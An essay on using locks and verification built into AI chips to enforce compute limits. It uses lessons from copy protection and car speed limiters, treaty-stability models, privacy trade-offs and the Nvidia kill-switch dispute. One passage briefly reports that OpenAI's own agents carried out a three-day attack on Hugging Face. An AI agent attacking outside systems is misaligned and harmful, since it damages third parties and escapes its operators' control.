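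A lock that only delays violations can still be very valuable. William Volckmann (2024), in *The revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, studied 86 games that used Denuvo, a widely used copy protection system. When somebody broke the protection in the first week after release, the publisher lost an estimated 20% of its revenue on average. When the protection lasted 12 weeks, the loss was close to zero because most sales had already happened. A lock on AI chips would have to last much longer, since a model that is too dangerous to train may be just as dangerous a year later.

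Legislators expected the locks to need legal support. A 1996 treaty required its members to provide legal remedies against people who bypassed copy protection, and the United States did so in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a year before DeCSS appeared. The act bans bypassing the access controls on a protected work and distributing tools for doing so. Prosecuting the few people who make the tools is far easier than finding the millions who use them. Anyone who deliberately violates either ban for profit risks up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence.

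The law had mixed results. In 2000 the studios won a court order against *2600*, a hacker magazine that had published DeCSS, but copies had already spread worldwide. A Norwegian court acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, who helped write the program, in 2003. The law also hindered legitimate research. In 2001 the music industry warned a team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten not to present its work on breaking a music watermark. The team withdrew its paper from a conference but published it later. Aarne and Petrie want independent researchers to attack samples of flexHEG devices, so any law against tampering with AI chips would need a clear exception for them.

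Such a law might work better for chips than it did for films. Anyone with a computer can use a tool that unlocks DVDs, but a tool that unlocks AI chips supports a huge training run only for someone who owns thousands of them. There are few such owners, and most have assets and a known address. This advantage doesn't extend to model weights, which people can copy as easily as a film once they are outside the protected hardware.

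### Speed assistance in cars

An intelligent speed assistance system gets the local speed limit from a digital map or a camera that reads road signs. It can warn the driver, hold the car to the limit unless the driver overrides it, or impose a limit that the driver can't exceed.

Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate (2005), in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, predicted that fitting every car in Britain with a hard speed limiter would prevent 20% of injury accidents and 37% of fatal ones. A limiter that drivers could switch off would prevent about half as many. These forecasts are based on the relationship between speed and accidents, since no country has fitted hard limiters of this kind to all its cars.

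Between 2004 and 2006, British researchers tested a speed limiter that drivers could override. Each of 79 drivers used a modified car on real roads for six months, with the limiter active during the middle four. Speeding fell while it was active, but the drivers most inclined to speed were also the most inclined to override it, so an override weakens the protection most for the people who most need it.

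Every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 must have speed assistance, but the EU chose a weaker design than a hard limit. A warning is enough, and drivers can override any limiter with the accelerator or switch the system off until the next start. A hard limit based on cameras and maps could be dangerous, because a misread sign or an outdated map could mean that a car on a motorway suddenly would not go faster than 30 km/h. Drivers who ignore the system still face ordinary speeding fines. Heavy lorries in the EU do have a hard limit of 90 km/h, which is much less prone to error because a single maximum speed requires no map or camera.

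A fixed FLOP limit on an AI chip is closer to the lorry's maximum speed, while a program that tries to recognise dangerous computations is closer to the camera that reads speed signs. An override would suit that kind of program. The chip could warn the owner, let the job continue and send a signed record to the regulator, so a false alarm would not shut down a hospital's computers. But this is monitoring built into the chip, and it would not stop a developer who was willing to accept the consequences.

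### The owner's resources and the value of a violation

The success rates of ignition interlocks are weak evidence of how well AI chips would resist a rich and patient owner. A drunk driver who defeats an interlock saves perhaps a $40 taxi fare and usually has no laboratory or staff, yet a fifth of the drivers in Washington tampered with theirs. A developer who expected to gain $1 billion from a forbidden training run could spend up to $10,000 on each of 100,000 chips before the violation became unprofitable. If a $20 million research project found a flaw that unlocked all the chips, the gain would be 50 times the cost.

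In another respect, the record of ignition interlocks understates how well a chip mechanism would work. Many offenders avoid the interlock by never installing it or by borrowing a car, and its effect ends when it is removed. If factories built the mechanism into every new AI chip, a developer would have trouble finding 100,000 chips without it, and it would not be scheduled for removal. Older chips would remain a gap until they became too slow to matter.

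A road safety measure can also be useful despite a failure rate that would be unacceptable for preventing a catastrophe. Preventing 64% of repeat drunk driving saves lives every year. Chips that stopped the same share of catastrophic training runs would still be worth having, but a government that considered even one such run intolerable would need other defences as well.

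## Verification or chip enforcement in agreements between states

Major states are the chip owners with the most money and patience, and no court can reliably punish them. If the United States and China both promised not to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without a safety evaluation, each would keep the promise only while it expected to lose by breaking it. Guarantee processors could help by letting each state prove that it was complying, or by enforcing the limit on both states' chips. But Aarne and Petrie, who helped design on-chip enforcement, conclude that a treaty would probably be more stable without it.

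### The two treaties

In a verification-based treaty, the states that can make AI chips would put guarantee processors on a significant fraction of their data-centre chips to prove that they were keeping to the agreed limits. The chips would not block violations, but if a state broke the limits or stopped supplying proof, the others would retaliate, probably by abandoning the limits too.

In a ruleset-based treaty, all or most of the chips would not train an unevaluated model beyond 10^26 FLOP. They would accept a new ruleset only if all the members, or a large majority, had signed it, so no state could lift the limit on its own chips by itself. A state could still leave gradually by making chips without the mechanism, but the others would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie add that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

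Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish forbidden computations from permitted ones. It therefore calls for technology that monitors computations in real time and ideally prevents violations. The lack of physical traces is a good reason to put a guarantee processor next to each chip, but a processor that only kept a signed record would supply the missing evidence as well as one that blocked forbidden computations.

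### A model of when a state would cheat

Aarne and Petrie's model has two rival states that have already joined a treaty. Keeping to it is worth 1 to each of them. If one state cheats and the other finds out, the treaty collapses and they race to develop the most powerful AI. The race ends either in a catastrophe for both or in victory for one. Catastrophe and defeat are both worth 0. Neither state has a reason to cheat if

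W × (1 − c) × q < 1

W is the value of winning the race (the paper calls it U(W)), c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put W between 2 and 10, while a state content with its current position would put it near 1. They set c at 10%, partly because the median researcher in a 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than the average future. The treaty is then stable if

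q < 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74

A state would therefore need nearly a three-in-four chance of winning the race before cheating made sense. With no treaty and even odds, racing would be worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675 to each side, so both would prefer the treaty. However, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Two states that would both gain from a treaty could fail to reach one simply because neither trusts the other.

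The result depends heavily on W, which nobody can measure. If W is 2, the highest safe value of q falls to 0.56, barely better than even odds. If W is 5, racing at even odds is worth 2.25, and neither state would want the treaty. Aarne and Petrie note that greater fear of catastrophe can offset a higher W. If W is 2 and c is 33%, the limit on q returns to about 0.75.

### Correcting the threshold

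If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at c > 1/W, but that doesn't follow from their inequality. A state certain to win has a q of 1, so the condition becomes

W × (1 − c) < 1

1 − c < 1/W

c > 1 − 1/W

The chance of avoiding catastrophe has to be below 1/W. The printed version applies that figure to the chance of catastrophe instead.

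| Value of winning (W) | Printed threshold for c | Correct threshold for c |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |

For states with a modest desire to win, the error makes treaties look harder to sustain than they are. For ambitious states it is more dangerous, because it can make an unsafe treaty look safe. With W at 4 and c at 30%, the printed threshold implies that the treaty is safe whatever a state's chance of winning if it cheats. But a state with a 90% chance would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.52 from cheating, far more than the 1 it gets from complying. The mistake does not affect the limit of 0.74, which comes directly from the inequality.

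### When only one side's chips are free

Aarne and Petrie favour verification because they expect it to keep q low. If one state cheats, its rival still has unrestricted chips and can start its own training run as soon as it discovers the violation. If discovery takes two weeks, the cheat gains a lead of about two weeks. Suppose this gives it a 60% chance of winning. Cheating is then worth

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81

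which is less than 1, so the treaty is stable.

Under a ruleset-based treaty, the cheat first has to defeat the chips. Opening them one at a time would be slow and might be noticed, but a secret flaw in the firmware could free all its chips at once while its rival's remained locked. The rival would have to find a flaw too, make new chips or spend many months opening its own enclosures. The rival might not be able to change the ruleset either, because the cheat could refuse to sign. If all this raised the cheat's chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth

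1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 1.22

and the treaty would be unstable. To deter a cheat with those odds, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed about 26%.

The 60% and 90% are illustrative, since nobody has estimated either chance. But Aarne and Petrie's reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures. A secret flaw frees the honest state's rival while leaving its own chips locked. They think even the possibility of such a flaw could make a ruleset-based treaty unacceptable to many key states.

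An emergency release could unlock the honest state's chips. But a state that could use the release on its own could also use it to leave the treaty suddenly, which the ruleset was meant to prevent. If the release needed the other side's consent, the cheat could refuse. A neutral body could decide, but the honest state would have to wait while the cheat was already training.

### How each treaty could collapse

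A verification-based treaty leaves both states with unrestricted chips. If the treaty collapsed, either state could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, and both would have a reason to skip safety tests. Under a ruleset-based treaty, the chips would stay locked even if the governments stopped speaking to each other. This would give diplomats time to repair the treaty, which is the main advantage of chip enforcement.

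In the model, the danger of a sudden race also makes verification more stable, because a state has less reason to start a race that is more likely to destroy it. If the race that followed a collapse carried a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, the value of cheating at 60% odds would fall from 0.81 to 0.72.

However, treaties can also collapse without anyone deciding that cheating is worthwhile. A faulty sensor might falsely indicate a violation, or a new leader might distrust the old evidence. If such accidents had a 2% chance each year of ending a verification-based treaty, and the race afterwards carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe from such a collapse would be about 3.7% over ten years. If a flaw had a 1% chance each year of destroying a ruleset-based treaty, and the race afterwards carried a 10% risk, the chance would be about 1% over the same period. These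 numbers are invented, and with others the verification-based treaty would be safer. But they show that the treaty with the weaker incentive to cheat is not always safer.

The ability to retaliate at once therefore has a drawback, because a state that responds within hours has little time to check whether the alarm was genuine. Aarne and Petrie accept that real disputes would range from a refused inspection to a secret data centre, and that a treaty's survival might depend on how states handled the minor ones. A state caught in a small violation could offer more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust. If a secret data centre were discovered, the state would find it harder to convince others that it had no more.

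They also suggest a limited role for chip enforcement in a verification-based treaty. A government might hide chips and claim it had lost them. If each chip needed an operating licence, the government could prove it was denying licences to the missing ones. Other states would then have less to fear if the chips really were lost, and the remaining chips would not be subject to a shared ruleset.

### A violation completed within hours

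Aarne and Petrie describe one case in which a ruleset-based treaty would be more stable, where a state could break the rules on a large scale for a short time and do catastrophic damage, or gain a decisive advantage, before anyone could respond. The threat of retaliation would then be useless. If q rose to 1, cheating would be worth 1.35 in their example. They add that if verification worked almost in real time, the state would have to finish extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, which in April 2025 they did not find particularly plausible.

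It is still implausible for training. To perform 10^26 FLOP in six hours, a state would need about 12 million of the chips in the example. Epoch's smuggling figures imply a world total of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents, so the state would need more than half of them to train a single model.

A finished model can act much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to link the three-day attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Attribution between states could take longer, because the suspected state would have no reason to search its own records. The Hugging Face attack disabled no government and left everyone able to respond, so it is not evidence that a state could win a contest with a rival this way.

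The incident is more relevant to the assumption that verification works almost in real time. If a state needed nine days to establish what had happened, a cheat would have nine days rather than a few hours to complete a decisive act. The United States and China were also poorly prepared to respond in November 2026. In September, their officials had discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two countries still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

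The evidence from 2026 therefore makes the exception somewhat more plausible, mainly because responses look slower than Aarne and Petrie assumed. But chip enforcement might still not solve the problem, because a limit on training would not stop an attack by a model that a state had already trained, and chips are much less effective for restricting the use of finished models than for limiting training.

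If a guarantee processor had a flaw like Mior, which attackers can exploit through software alone, one state could unlock its chips while its rival's stayed locked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verification mechanisms may be very difficult to protect against highly capable AI, so a state with a better model might find the flaw first. Forged proofs would also undermine a verification-based treaty, but the honest state could at least use its own chips once it discovered the forgery.

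### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to a rival state than see AI destroy both. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the highest safe value of q in their example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68, because a state that finds defeat less bad has less to fear from starting a race.

That change also weakens the threat of retaliation. In the original model, a state that discovers cheating has nothing to lose by joining the race, because defeat is as bad as catastrophe. If defeat is survivable and the race is very dangerous, the honest state might do better to let the cheating state win, so the fear of catastrophe that can discourage cheating can also discourage retaliation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a pause agreed between a leading and a following country. In its scenario, a race that begins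 at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than resume development, so its threat to resume is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable.

The calculation for the ruleset-based treaty also leaves out what a state loses if it looks for a flaw and fails, because it starts after the cheat has found one. Suppose success is worth 1.22, and failure leads to discovery and a race at even odds, worth 0.675. The search is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 60%. But if nobody ever notices a failed search, the state loses little by trying, and even a small chance of success could justify the expense. Such research takes place in a laboratory and looks much like legitimate work on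 making chips more secure. A ruleset-based treaty therefore also needs a way to find out what each state's security laboratories are doing.

The model also covers only whether a state stays in a treaty, but the leading state must first be persuaded to join. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join for plausible values of W and c. With their example values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08, more than the treaty. To join, it would have to put the risk of catastrophe above about 17% or receive concessions that made the treaty worth more than 1.08. A lagging state is less likely to win a race, so it has more to gain from the treaty, which helps explain why hawks in the leading state would distrust the offer.

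The model also leaves out other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States and China were the only countries to stop, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Two states might therefore abandon a treaty because a third was catching up, even if they trusted each other completely.

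### How a treaty weakens over time

In Aarne and Petrie's model, states face the same odds on every day of the treaty, but in Gan's the odds change because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power and takes less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI models has not changed.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader's frozen model. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. As this time shrinks, the leader needs more monitoring to catch the follower in time. Each country will pay for monitoring only while the cost is less than what it gains from cooperation. In Gan's main example, this holds only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to overtake, so the agreement can last until about month 19. Halving the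 cost of monitoring extends it to month 32, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting.

The last workable date also depends on how quickly the leader can respond. If it needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, that date moves from month 19 to month 11. There would be even less time if the two countries had equal computing power. A follower still six months behind would then catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement would be possible only with cheaper monitoring.

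These dates come from assumed values, not measurements. Gan does not model chip enforcement, but the reasoning suggests it would have an advantage. Under verification alone, each new data centre makes a later violation faster. If every new chip enforced the pause, new data centres would not add to the computing power available for a secret run unless someone defeated the mechanism. This advantage grows the longer the treaty lasts, but a longer treaty also allows more time to find a flaw in the mechanism.

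A treaty that removes the incentive to cheat may still be too weak where one successful violation could do irreversible harm. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detecting cheating in time is enough at the start to deter a rational follower, because cheating would then be worth no more than complying. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would be willing to pay for.

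### The treaties people have proposed

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the most detailed verification-based treaty. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit used in this example, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A council led by the United States and China would oversee the treaty. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

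At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Members would later develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, mainly to allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, a rule that no chip could enforce. Members would pressure violators with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt dangerous development if necessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

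*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a regime that relies more on prevention. Its "Compute Pause Button" would use tamper-proof limits on FLOP, licences that chips can check offline, and fixed clusters. The goal is to make dangerous training technically infeasible as well as illegal. The paper also proposes a global chip registry, checks on customers, audits and fines, and compares the technical, tracking and legal measures to the legs of a tripod. If prevention failed, the regime would rely on much the same methods as a verification-based treaty.

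*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only treaties that use hardware to prevent violations, but it still counts an institution to penalise violations among the basic parts of an agreement. It assesses only whether the technical mechanisms could work, and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

Plan A is the future that AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training happens only in audited clusters. The treaty relies on verification, and its five-year pause is much longer than the 19 months in Gan's main example. Gan finds that cheaper monitoring, faster responses and shared commitments to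 safety research could all extend an agreement.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken its promise but does not give the state a reason to keep accepting the treaty as leaders and the balance of power change. States would also have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the initial declarations. Under Plan A, those declarations should cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power. A ruleset would partly answer the objection, because a state that changed its mind could not leave quickly, but a government that foresaw this might refuse to sign.

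The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American defence think tank, is more sceptical of any treaty. It argues that counting and capping weapons is the wrong approach for AI, a general-purpose technology in which states compete over chips, factories and talent. It also argues that China gains from slowing everyone else because it is behind. The model partly supports that concern, since the lagging state has more to gain from a treaty. But the leader can also gain if it fears catastrophe enough, and chips are one of the inputs that inspectors can count.

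The state of the hardware will also limit which treaties are possible. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature. They would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take about four more years before enough chips had them. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chip enforcement might be ready just in time for a pause in 2035, but an agreement in 2029 would have to start with inspectors.

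### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At their November summit in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, according to the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The two states therefore have no agreed text against which to verify compliance, and no rule precise enough for a chip to enforce. Trump also said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

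Smaller steps are under discussion. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides would work on ways to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. IFP recommends that the American government use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. The two countries could begin that work with existing chips and without giving each other any power over their data centres.

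## Who controls the rules, and what that means for privacy and power

States hesitate to put a shared ruleset on their chips because whoever can change the rules can decide what everyone else may compute. Companies and citizens have the same reason to be wary. Dalrymple hoped self-checking chips would protect people from both surveillance and abuses of power. Whether they would do so depends on what the chips report and who signs their updates.

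### What an outsider learns

Suppose a regulator wants to check whether a company with 100,000 AI chips has kept to the 10^26 FLOP limit. Most ways of checking also reveal other information about the company.

| Method | What the regulator learns | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Where the chips are, how many there are and whether anyone has opened them | The computation, if inspectors look only at the hardware |
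| Usage log | Anything from a yes-or-no answer to the full details of a training run | Everything except the answer, if the chips summarise the log themselves |
| Location signal | Which chip is replying and roughly where it is | The exact address and the computation |
| Licence renewal | That someone still wants to use the chip, and sometimes how hard it has worked | What the chip computed |
| Check made wholly on the chip | Nothing | Everything |

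Usage logs vary the most in how much they reveal. The raw records of a training run can include the data, the model's design and snapshots of its weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Guarantee processors could reduce these records to a signed statement that the run's total computation stayed below 10^26 FLOP. But if applying the rule requires human judgement, somebody has to read the details. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting the regulator's representative read them in a controlled room, under the company's supervision, and leave with only what they can remember.

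A location signal usually reveals at most which country a chip is in. The chip can make the location less precise by delaying its reply until the result only just confirms that it is in the permitted region. Or it can query a server without identifying itself, time the answer, and report only that it is somewhere allowed. But a server close to the data centre could locate the chip much more precisely.

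A licence that covers a set amount of computing reveals more about how a chip is used than one that covers a set time. If a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second uses up an allowance of 10^21 FLOP in 29 days, the authority can work out that it averaged 40% of its peak speed. The authority could probably guess from the renewal dates of all 100,000 chips when the company had started a big training run.

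Blocking has its clearest privacy advantage over conventional monitoring when a regulator wants to confirm that something did not happen. Under monitoring, a company would have to account for everything its chips did to show that it carried out no forbidden runs. A chip that blocks such runs needs to examine only the current job, and no outsider has to learn about the others.

But most of that advantage comes from checking the work on the chip itself, which doesn't require the chip to block anything. Petrie and colleagues describe a proof that shows only that a set of devices has complied with a ruleset up to a given date. Compared with a chip that blocks violations, the only extra information this reveals is whether the devices complied.

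Enforcement also creates a privacy risk. If a chip has to install new rules to keep working, a later rule could require it to report on its owner. Petrie and colleagues therefore conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's vision is probably to use the chips for verification, and perhaps for commitments that owners choose themselves, with no forced updates. On-chip enforcement would be less intrusive than officials reading logs, but its designers doubt that it would protect privacy better than on-chip verification. Early versions would also need a registry and inspections, which would reduce the privacy advantage over reading logs.

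### Who signs the next rule

The power to sign a new ruleset could go to almost anyone, and each choice carries a different danger.

| Who signs | What this makes possible | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | A company can limit its own chips and prove it | The company can drop the limit when its commitment ends |
| The manufacturer | One company can quickly repair every chip it has sold | It has commercial interests and must obey its own government |
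| One government | Officials can respond to an emergency within hours | They can use the rules against rivals or critics |
| Several states, unanimously | No state has to accept a rule it opposes | One state can block a rule that the others need |
| A large majority of states | One state cannot hold up the rest | The majority can single out one state |

For now, manufacturers hold most of the power over the rules. Nvidia signs the firmware for its own chips, but a data centre can usually delay installing an update. It would lose that choice if the rules expired and had to be renewed by an update.

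Letting only one government sign operating licences is dangerous partly because it could then stop chip owners with little effort. To stop 1,000 owners through the courts, officials would have to find each one, prepare a case and persuade a judge. With operating licences, they could stop all 1,000 by declining to sign. Ordinary enforcement takes time and money, which protects innocent people as well as guilty ones.

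Aarne and Petrie's report on international uses of flexHEG sketches a system in which a few major states or blocs must all sign each change. Smaller states could act together as one signatory. This would make it hard to use the chips for one government's political goals, but the state most willing to take risks would decide how strict new rules could be. If four of five signatories wanted to lower the limit on training compute from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the fifth refused, the limit would stay at 10^26. A cautious state could also veto an increase. Unanimity therefore tends to preserve the first limit everyone accepted, even as developers learn to train more dangerous models within it.

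The alternative is to let a rule pass with k of n votes. A state can then block a rule alone only if it holds more than n − k votes. If a rule needs ten of 15 votes, for example, a state needs six to block it. Aarne and Petrie put the minimum at n − k, which is one too few, because five votes against the rule would still leave the ten it needs.

A state without a veto would have reason to worry that the others could slow down a type of chip or model it used more than anyone else, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. But they also see a case for letting a large majority overrule one state, since that could stop a leading AI power from dominating the others. States might agree to this before they knew which of them would lead.

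### Expiry and deadlock

Rules expire so that owners cannot keep an old, looser version. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last a month, while programmers find the worst bugs, and that later ones might last longer. But a failed negotiation could stop every chip. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could even refuse to sign to shut down everyone else's.

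To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of signatories extend the existing rules than it takes to change them. It is hard to choose that number well. Suppose there are N signatories and an extension needs m of them. Any m states could then agree to a stricter ruleset in public and secretly extend the old one for some of their own data centres. Any N − m + 1 states could refuse to sign an extension and bring all the chips to a halt. With five signatories, the choices look like this:

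| Signatures needed for an extension | States needed to extend old rules secretly | States needed to stop every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to N + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. If there were three signatories and two had to agree to an extension, any two could make demands of the third by threatening to let the rules expire.

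Secret extensions would be riskier for a state if its chips had to prove which version they were running, though it could claim that some had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

Some people might want to keep the veto because they think AI that could endanger everyone should be developed only with the consent of all the major states. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most workable if the veto applied only to chips used for research and development. Chips running finished models could keep operating under a fixed set of basic rules, so that a diplomatic quarrel would not shut down a hospital that relies on them.

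### Protecting owners from the rule-makers

Aarne and Petrie compare those basic rules to a bill of rights. Any small enough cluster with a slow enough connection to the outside world could always run whatever its owner liked, so no authority could censor small models everywhere.

The size of the guaranteed cluster matters. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the largest openly published models. A guarantee for clusters of that size would protect a dissident who wanted to run such a model, but also a criminal who wanted to do the same. Aarne and Petrie would set the size near what malicious users could probably obtain anyway, so that the guarantee gave those users little extra.

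Authorities could also permanently approve particular workloads, such as a common weather simulation or a model running with certain safeguards. If they approved the most popular models, most chips that serve the public might never need an operating licence. But nobody could withdraw an approval, and Petrie and colleagues warn that people may discover how a model can be misused only long after its release. They also warn that a state able to approve its own workloads could undermine an international ruleset.

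A more ambitious safeguard would prevent certain rules from ever being added, such as one that made chips report on their owners. This would require firmware that nobody could update and an exact definition of terms such as "backdoor". A ban on rules that disadvantage one country would be even harder to write, because a limit on chips with a certain memory design might look neutral but affect only one country's chips. The rule-makers might also decline to restrict themselves.

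A simpler version is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. The chips would need no special firmware for this, because owners who could refuse updates would install only the ones that loosened the rules. But regulators could not tighten the rules in response to a new danger, so they would have to start with very strict ones. Aarne and Petrie imagine that, after a major incident, regulators would ban all work above a moderate FLOP limit, then add exceptions as researchers showed that particular kinds of work were safe.

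Licences can have similar protections. If a chip accepted a licence from any one of several governments, its owner would lose the use of it only if all of them refused, but the most lenient government would then set the standard. For location locks, the chip could query the server anonymously, so that the server's operator could not choose to ignore a particular owner. Aarne and Petrie would also put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, never on personal devices, and write limits on its use into national laws or even constitutions.

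### The dispute over the H20

The Chinese government raised the question of control before any of these mechanisms existed. On 31 July 2025, soon after the United States allowed sales of the H20 to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" security risks in the chip and to provide documents.

According to TRT World (2025), the regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking on exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It based the summons on Chinese laws covering cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

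The suspicion about the H20 had some basis in American politics, whether or not it was correct. In May 2025 Foster had announced his plan to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting. Bangkok Post's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* reported that Foster and independent experts believed much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, called for the government to explore location checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

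Nvidia could not easily prove its denial, because outsiders cannot fully examine its proprietary firmware. A Chinese buyer would also have had to consider what a future American law might make Nvidia add, even if the buyer believed the denial. But the dispute does not clearly show that tracking drives customers away, because the Chinese government also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it another reason to question Nvidia's.

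### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Days later, Nvidia published its general case against remote shutdown, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that a built-in switch would help hackers, since anyone who gained control of it could disable equipment all over the world. Nvidia notes that medical scanners and air-traffic radar use its processors. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

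Part of this argument concerns controls hidden from the user, but FlexHEG's designers propose a published mechanism that buyers would know about. The argument about hackers is harder to answer. If every chip depended on one licensing authority, hackers could steal its signing key and issue false licences, or shut the authority down and eventually stop every chip. Requiring signatures from several governments would make a stolen key less useful but a shutdown easier. The examples of scanners and radar are weaker, because regulators could leave that equipment out of a rule for large data centres.

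Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the American government introduced in 1993. It let officials decrypt messages with keys held in reserve. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access by trying about 65,000 false identification codes until the chip accepted one. This supports Nvidia's view that such controls contain flaws and lose public trust. But the flaw let users escape the control, and a similar flaw in an AI chip would make enforcement fail.

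Nvidia preferred optional software that customers controlled. It still held that position in December 2025, when TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described a location tool that customers could choose to install. President Trump had just said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, though analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it. Nvidia gave up the principle of customer choice it had defended in November 2026, when it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its tracking tool.

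Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the American government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully" (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times put those words in a headline, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Any American company would have to say the same, but it means that a foreign buyer can rely on a promise from Nvidia never to install a kill switch only as long as American law lets Nvidia keep it.

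Nvidia has almost no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, so it has more to lose in other countries. Trade groups predict that compulsory tracking would give Chinese companies more of the market there, as Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports. These groups have an interest in saying so, and nobody has tested the prediction yet. Tracking need not alarm owners who control it, and Google already tracks its own AI chips for security, according to Bangkok Post's sources, but foreign buyers object to a system that reports to a government other than their own.

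### Whether open designs could earn trust

Supporters of flexHEG think other countries might trust a design they could examine and rules that no single government could change. Open-source projects already exist for some of the parts, including OpenTitan, a security chip, and seL4, the core of an operating system.

Publishing the design might not be enough to rule out hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, had planted subtle weaknesses in two public encryption standards. They therefore suggest that rival states design the system together and justify each choice to one another. A state that wanted to hide a weakness would then have to give a plausible reason for the choice that created it. Joint design matters most for the tamper-proof enclosure, which is harder to verify than the software.

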